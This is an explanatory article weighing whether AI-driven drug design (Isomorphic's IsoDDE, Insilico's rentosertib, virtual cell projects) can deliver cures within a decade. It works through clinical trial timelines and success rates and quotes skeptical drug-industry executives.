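Steve Quake, then head of science at the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, described cell biology as "90% experimental and 10% computational" and said that AI could invert the ratio, according to Biohub's *Ground Truths podcast with Eric Topol*. The organizations trying to invert it are currently funding many experiments. In February 2025, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative launched the Billion Cells Project to produce a public dataset of a billion cells, using common kits and protocols so that results from different laboratories could be combined. In 2026, Google DeepMind and Isomorphic joined the Virtual Biology Initiative, which gathers data for AI models of cells and is led by Biohub, the research institute that Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan fund.

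Common protocols matter because more data do not always help. When Mao and colleagues added one dataset to their models' training, all six measures they reported improved on average, but adding another from the same earlier study made all six worse. Adjusting the datasets to a common baseline helped a little, raising the share of changes predicted in the right direction from 57 per cent to between 61 and 63 per cent.

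Companies in the field describe their near-term aims much as Hassabis does. As Axios' *The race to build a virtual cell* explains, the goal is to filter out weak drug ideas early, not to replace animal studies or clinical trials. Eric Xing, co-founder of GenBio AI, said in August 2026 that his firm would soon release "the world's first implementation of the virtual cell", although the 2012 simulation of a bacterium arguably came first.

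Even a good filter would need new measurements whenever researchers applied it to conditions unlike those in its training data. In one of Mao and colleagues' tests, the models had to predict drug responses in cancer cell lines chosen to be unlike those they were trained on. The overlap between the predicted and actual lists of affected genes fell by 21 per cent compared with randomly chosen lines, while the overall correlation fell by only 3 per cent. The correlation alone would hardly have revealed the problem, so researchers needed experiments on those cells to detect it.

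## Can faster drug design bring cures within ten years?

Even if AI can propose a promising drug molecule in days, testing it in animals and people takes years, and most candidates turn out not to work well enough or to do too much harm. Whether cures arrive within a decade therefore depends heavily on how much AI can change the testing.

### From a target to an approved drug

Drug developers begin by choosing a target. Chemists look for a molecule that binds to it, then alter the molecule until it is potent, reaches the right tissue and shows no obvious sign of toxicity. Preclinical tests in cells and animals help set a safe first dose for people. Phase 1 trials, usually in a few dozen volunteers, check safety and dosage. Phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works, typically in up to a few hundred patients. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands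 of patients. A regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), then reviews the evidence.

The Biotechnology Innovation Organization (BIO), an American trade group, calculated averages from thousands of drug programmes in *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020*:

| Stage | Average time | Share of drugs that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 2.3 years | 52.0% |
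| Phase 2 | 3.6 years | 28.9% |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 years | 57.8% |
| Regulatory review | 1.3 years | 90.6% |

Multiplying the four shares gives a drug's chance of approval when it enters phase 1:

0.520 × 0.289 × 0.578 × 0.906 ≈ 0.079

About 8 per cent of drug candidates are approved, so developers need about 13 candidates for each approved drug. *Inside Big Pharma and VC's big bet on AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives a similar failure rate of 90 per cent and a cost of more than $2 billion per medicine. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) cites $2.6 billion and up to 15 years for the whole process.

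BIO's figures for the three trial phases add up to 9.2 years. OpenAI gives a shorter average of nearly 7.5 years, and Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an article in *MIT Technology Review*, puts it at seven.

### A drug designed in a month

Suppose AI designs a molecule in December 2026 and the preclinical tests take 18 months, which would be quick. Phase 1 then begins in mid-2028. If the trials last seven years and the review takes BIO's average of 1.3 years, the drug is approved in late 2036. If the trials last 9.2 years, it is approved around the start of 2039. Designing the molecule in a day would bring either date forward by less than a month. Both dates assume the drug succeeds, and about twelve out of thirteen don't.

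The decade "or so" in Hassabis's 60 Minutes forecast ends in about April 2035. To be approved by then, a drug would have to enter phase 1 by about the end of 2026 on the shorter timetable, or have entered in 2024 on the longer one.

Ending all disease would also take many candidates. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* points out that cancer alone is more than 200 diseases. At BIO's success rate, one approved drug for each would require about 2,500 candidates, and many of the approved drugs would not be cures. Lichtenberg says the goal is a process that generates "dozens of drugs each year". If that means approved drugs, even two dozen a year would require about 300 new candidates to enter trials annually.

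AI could reduce those numbers by raising the success rate. If 90 per cent of drugs passed phase 1 and nothing else changed, developers would need about seven candidates per approval. Doubling only the phase 2 success rate would reduce the number to about six, and both changes together would bring it below four. Colin Murdoch, then Isomorphic's president, hoped to go much further and wanted researchers to have "100% conviction" that a drug would work before they tested it in people, according to *Alphabet’s Isomorphic Labs has grand ambitions to ‘solve all diseases’ with AI* (Nolan, 2025).

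Even then, the drug in the example would not reach patients before late 2036. Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist who writes about drug development, told Transformer that better odds of success do not make it faster to prove that a drug works. She is right about any single drug, but by BIO's averages, a company that tests its candidates one after another loses almost six years when one fails at the end of phase 2. With higher success rates, some diseases would therefore get their first effective drug sooner, especially those with few candidates.

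Shorter trials would make a bigger difference to the date. If AI halved their length, the drug designed in December 2026 could win approval in 2033 or 2034, within Hassabis's decade. In 2020, the first COVID-19 vaccines went even faster, from first human trial to authorization in less than a year, because developers overlapped the phases and so many people were catching the virus that the trials could show a difference within months.

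Trials for most diseases take longer than that to show whether a treatment works. To learn whether a cancer treatment keeps people in remission for five years, doctors have to wait five years. An exceptionally good drug would make recruitment faster, because the number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect. A drug twice as effective can be tested in about a quarter as many patients, but the wait for each patient's outcome is just as long.

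Researchers could avoid some of that wait by measuring a biomarker that reliably predicts the outcome, such as the level of a protein in the blood. AI might help find such biomarkers, but as Transformer notes, it would have to learn from human trials, which for now would run at their present pace.

### Isomorphic's software and its missed date

Isomorphic has published evidence that its design software has improved, but it has no results from patients. In February 2026 it announced IsoDDE, its own set of AI models for designing drugs. AlphaFold 3 had struggled with proteins and small molecules unlike those in its training data. To measure this problem, an outside group had built Runs N' Poses, a benchmark that sorts test cases by their similarity to the training data. In the least similar cases, IsoDDE placed the small molecule correctly 50 per cent of the time, compared with 23.3 per cent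 for AlphaFold 3, according to Clinical Laboratory International. *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that the gap was narrower for more familiar structures.

Isomorphic ran these tests itself, using a benchmark from outside the company. It described the results in a technical report but kept the model private, and Scientific American reported that scientists building open-source tools were "left guessing" how to match it. The improvement is large, but IsoDDE was wrong in half of the hardest cases, so chemists still need to check its predictions in such cases.

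Besides predicting a molecule's position, IsoDDE does other things drug designers need. It estimates how tightly a molecule will bind, and Isomorphic Labs says these estimates are more accurate than those of the best physics-based methods and take a fraction of the time and cost. It can also find places on a protein where a drug might attach, using only the amino acid sequence. On a difficult set of 334 antibodies paired with their targets, it made highly accurate predictions 2.3 times as often as AlphaFold 3.

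In autumn 2026 Max Jaderberg, Murdoch's successor as president, wrote an account of the company's first five years. There are about 10^60 possible drug-like small molecules, while a conventional screening library holds between 100,000 and a billion. IsoDDE can search the full range of possible molecules in days, according to 新智元's *哈萨比斯嫡系交卷！AI用几天打穿10的60次方化学宇宙，制药业迎“iPhone时刻* (2026), a highly enthusiastic summary of Jaderberg's account. IsoDDE generates promising designs and improves them in repeated rounds.

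The company has been slower to start clinical trials. In 2025 Hassabis said that it would have AI-designed drugs in trials by the end of that year. In July 2025 Murdoch told Nolan that the next big milestone was "starting to put these things into human beings", and that the company was "getting very close". On 20 January 2026 Hassabis moved the date to the end of 2026, which Reuters' *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* (2026) described as a delay.

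In May, Hassabis told Bloomberg that he "misspoke" about the original date and had meant preclinical trials, which Isomorphic had begun, as Quartz reported. That is possible, since the two terms are easy to confuse in an interview. But Murdoch was clearly talking about tests in people, which he thought were close. Even if Hassabis misspoke, the company seems to have expected to begin human trials sooner than it has.

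Investors are still backing the company. On 17 November 2026, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced a $5 billion funding round led by Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital, with more money from Alphabet. It had already raised $600 million in 2025 and $2.1 billion in May 2026, so the total is now $7.7 billion. Jensen (2026) reports in *AI drugmaker Isomorphic restocks with $5B fundraise* that the two 2026 rounds were the largest in biotechnology that year.

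Large drug companies have also signed deals with Isomorphic. In 2024 Eli Lilly agreed to pay $45 million upfront and Novartis $37.5 million, with much more to follow if the research met its milestones. Johnson & Johnson joined in January 2026. Robinson (2026) reports in *MSD & Isomorphic Labs Partner on Oncology AI Drug Discovery* that MSD agreed in November to combine its own data with Isomorphic's software in cancer research. These deals show that experienced drug developers think the software is worth trying, but most of the payment depends on results.

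In the November announcement, Isomorphic reported positive preclinical results in cancer and immunology, and Hassabis spoke of "driving our first therapeutic programs towards clinical trials". The company did not publish the data, name its first candidate or say when it would give a drug to a person. On 4 December, less than four weeks before the revised deadline, Newsroom America wrote in a summary that Isomorphic had not begun any human trials.

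### Rentosertib, an AI-designed drug tested in patients

Another company, Insilico Medicine, has got further. It used AI both to choose a target, an enzyme called TNIK, and to design a drug, rentosertib, for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. Insilico took about 18 months to get from the target to a candidate ready for preclinical development.

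In June 2025 *Nature Medicine* published the results of a phase 2a trial, an early test in patients. The researchers randomly assigned 71 people in China to one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was getting the drug. The main aim was to check safety. Depending on the dosing schedule, 72 to 83 per cent of patients on the drug had at least one adverse event, compared with 71 per cent on placebo. Liver problems and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment.

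The researchers also measured how much air patients could force out after a deep breath, which normally declines as the disease progresses. That volume rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the 18 people on the highest daily dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the 17 on placebo. This result is encouraging, and it is stronger evidence than any prediction about binding. But the groups were so small that the uncertainty ranges overlap, from 10.9 to 185.9 millilitres for the drug and from −116.1 to 75.6 for the placebo. Twelve weeks is also too short to show whether patients live longer.

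Insilico had selected rentosertib by early 2021, and in September 2026 *Cossed Wires* (Boykey Sidley, 2026) still called the treatment promising. As of August 2026, according to Transformer, no drug that its developer described as AI-discovered had reached the market. Rentosertib is good evidence that AI can shorten the early work, and also that years of testing follow.

### What drug developers and doctors say

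In November 2026 several doctors and drug executives rejected a forecast much like Hassabis's. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had told prospective investors that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, called this impossible. The cardiologist Eric Topol is "very optimistic" about what AI can do for health, but he also called it impossible, in a post reproduced in *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back* (Marcus, 2026). Hassabis was speaking of all disease over a similar period, so the objections apply at least as strongly to his forecast.

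Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, had already called such projections "complete BS", Shrivastav reports in *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?*. According to 金融界's *Vertex执行董事长称AI在5至10年内治愈大多数人类疾病是胡说，尚无完全由AI设计药物获批上市* (2026), he was responding to Amodei's claim in September that most human diseases could be cured in five to ten years. Leiden said Vertex had asked about 50 AI companies to analyse data on 10,000 compounds, and that none had produced a drug that worked.

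That objection is serious because it rests on experience with many companies. However, they were searching an existing collection, which may not have contained a good drug, while IsoDDE designs new molecules. Leiden also complained that AI doesn't work on its own, but Isomorphic employs experienced drug developers alongside its AI researchers.

Other executives doubt that biologists understand disease well enough. Pascal Soriot, chief executive of AstraZeneca, thinks disease and biology are so complex that it is too early to say AI will cure cancer, according to 东方财富网's *龙头药企高管集体为“AI治愈疾病”叙事降温* (2026). Dave Ricks, chief executive of Eli Lilly, says that predicting a protein's structure is perhaps one of a thousand kinds of problems in drug discovery, according to Angelo (2026), in *Tech giants see a cure for cancer in AI*. In his reply to Amodei, Ricks called the map of biology "still largely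 a blank page".

Ricks's company, Lilly, is one of Isomorphic's partners, and he thinks the way forward is to keep adding narrow prediction models, which is close to Hassabis's plan. The two men disagree mainly about how many models it will take and how soon anyone can build them.

The best answer to Soriot and Ricks is that AI could help biologists choose better targets. Vertex's record suggests how much that might help. In Fortune, Leiden put the company's success rate in trials at over 70 per cent, against 10 to 20 per cent for the industry. Vertex made its name with drugs for cystic fibrosis, which has a known genetic cause, so its researchers had a good idea of what to target. If AI could find equally clear causes for other diseases, more drugs would probably succeed. But many common diseases may have no single cause, and AI has not yet proved good at choosing targets. Bilodeau notes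 that Verge Genomics used AI to identify a drug for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, but that the drug failed to get beyond an early trial.

Fiona Marshall, who leads biomedical research at another partner, Novartis, accepts that AI could eventually take five years off drug discovery. But she doesn't expect it to let anyone skip safety trials in people, according to Lichtenberg. Ricks likewise described "randomized human proof" as "the long pole in the tent", meaning the part that takes longest. Hassabis largely agrees, though he hopes AI can shorten the trials.

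AI could also screen out toxic molecules before trials begin. Bilodeau reports that the few AI drugs to reach the clinic have tended to do better than others in phase 1, which mainly tests safety, though the advantage might not last in later testing. That would make sense, because predicting toxicity doesn't show whether developers have chosen the right target, and a safe drug can still do nothing for the disease.

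Some of the time in trials goes into administration, which AI can already reduce. Constantin reports Anthropic's claim that its tools have cut the time needed to write trial reports "from months to minutes". Marc Raynaud and colleagues reviewed the use of AI to recruit participants and to decide sooner whether a treatment deserves further testing. According to Nordqvist's *How AI is changing the pharmaceutical industry* (2026), they concluded that the tools need validation before anyone can trust the promised savings.

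Regulators could help by accepting computed evidence in place of some experiments, and the FDA has started to move that way. In January 2025 it published draft guidance on how companies should show that an AI model is credible enough to support a regulatory decision. Under the draft, companies need more evidence the more a decision depends on the model and the worse the consequences of an error. In April 2025 the agency announced a plan to phase out animal testing for antibody drugs and some others. Computer models of toxicity would partly replace the animal tests, and this could shorten the preclinical stage.

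In June 2025 the FDA also introduced a voucher for drugs that serve national priorities, which it aims to review in one or two months instead of the usual ten to twelve. For the drug designed in December 2026, a two-month review would bring approval forward by about a year, to late 2035 at the earliest. Amodei wants regulators to go further and fast-track drugs that work unusually well. Teslo would prefer more and faster early trials in people, which would also give AI models more human data to learn from.
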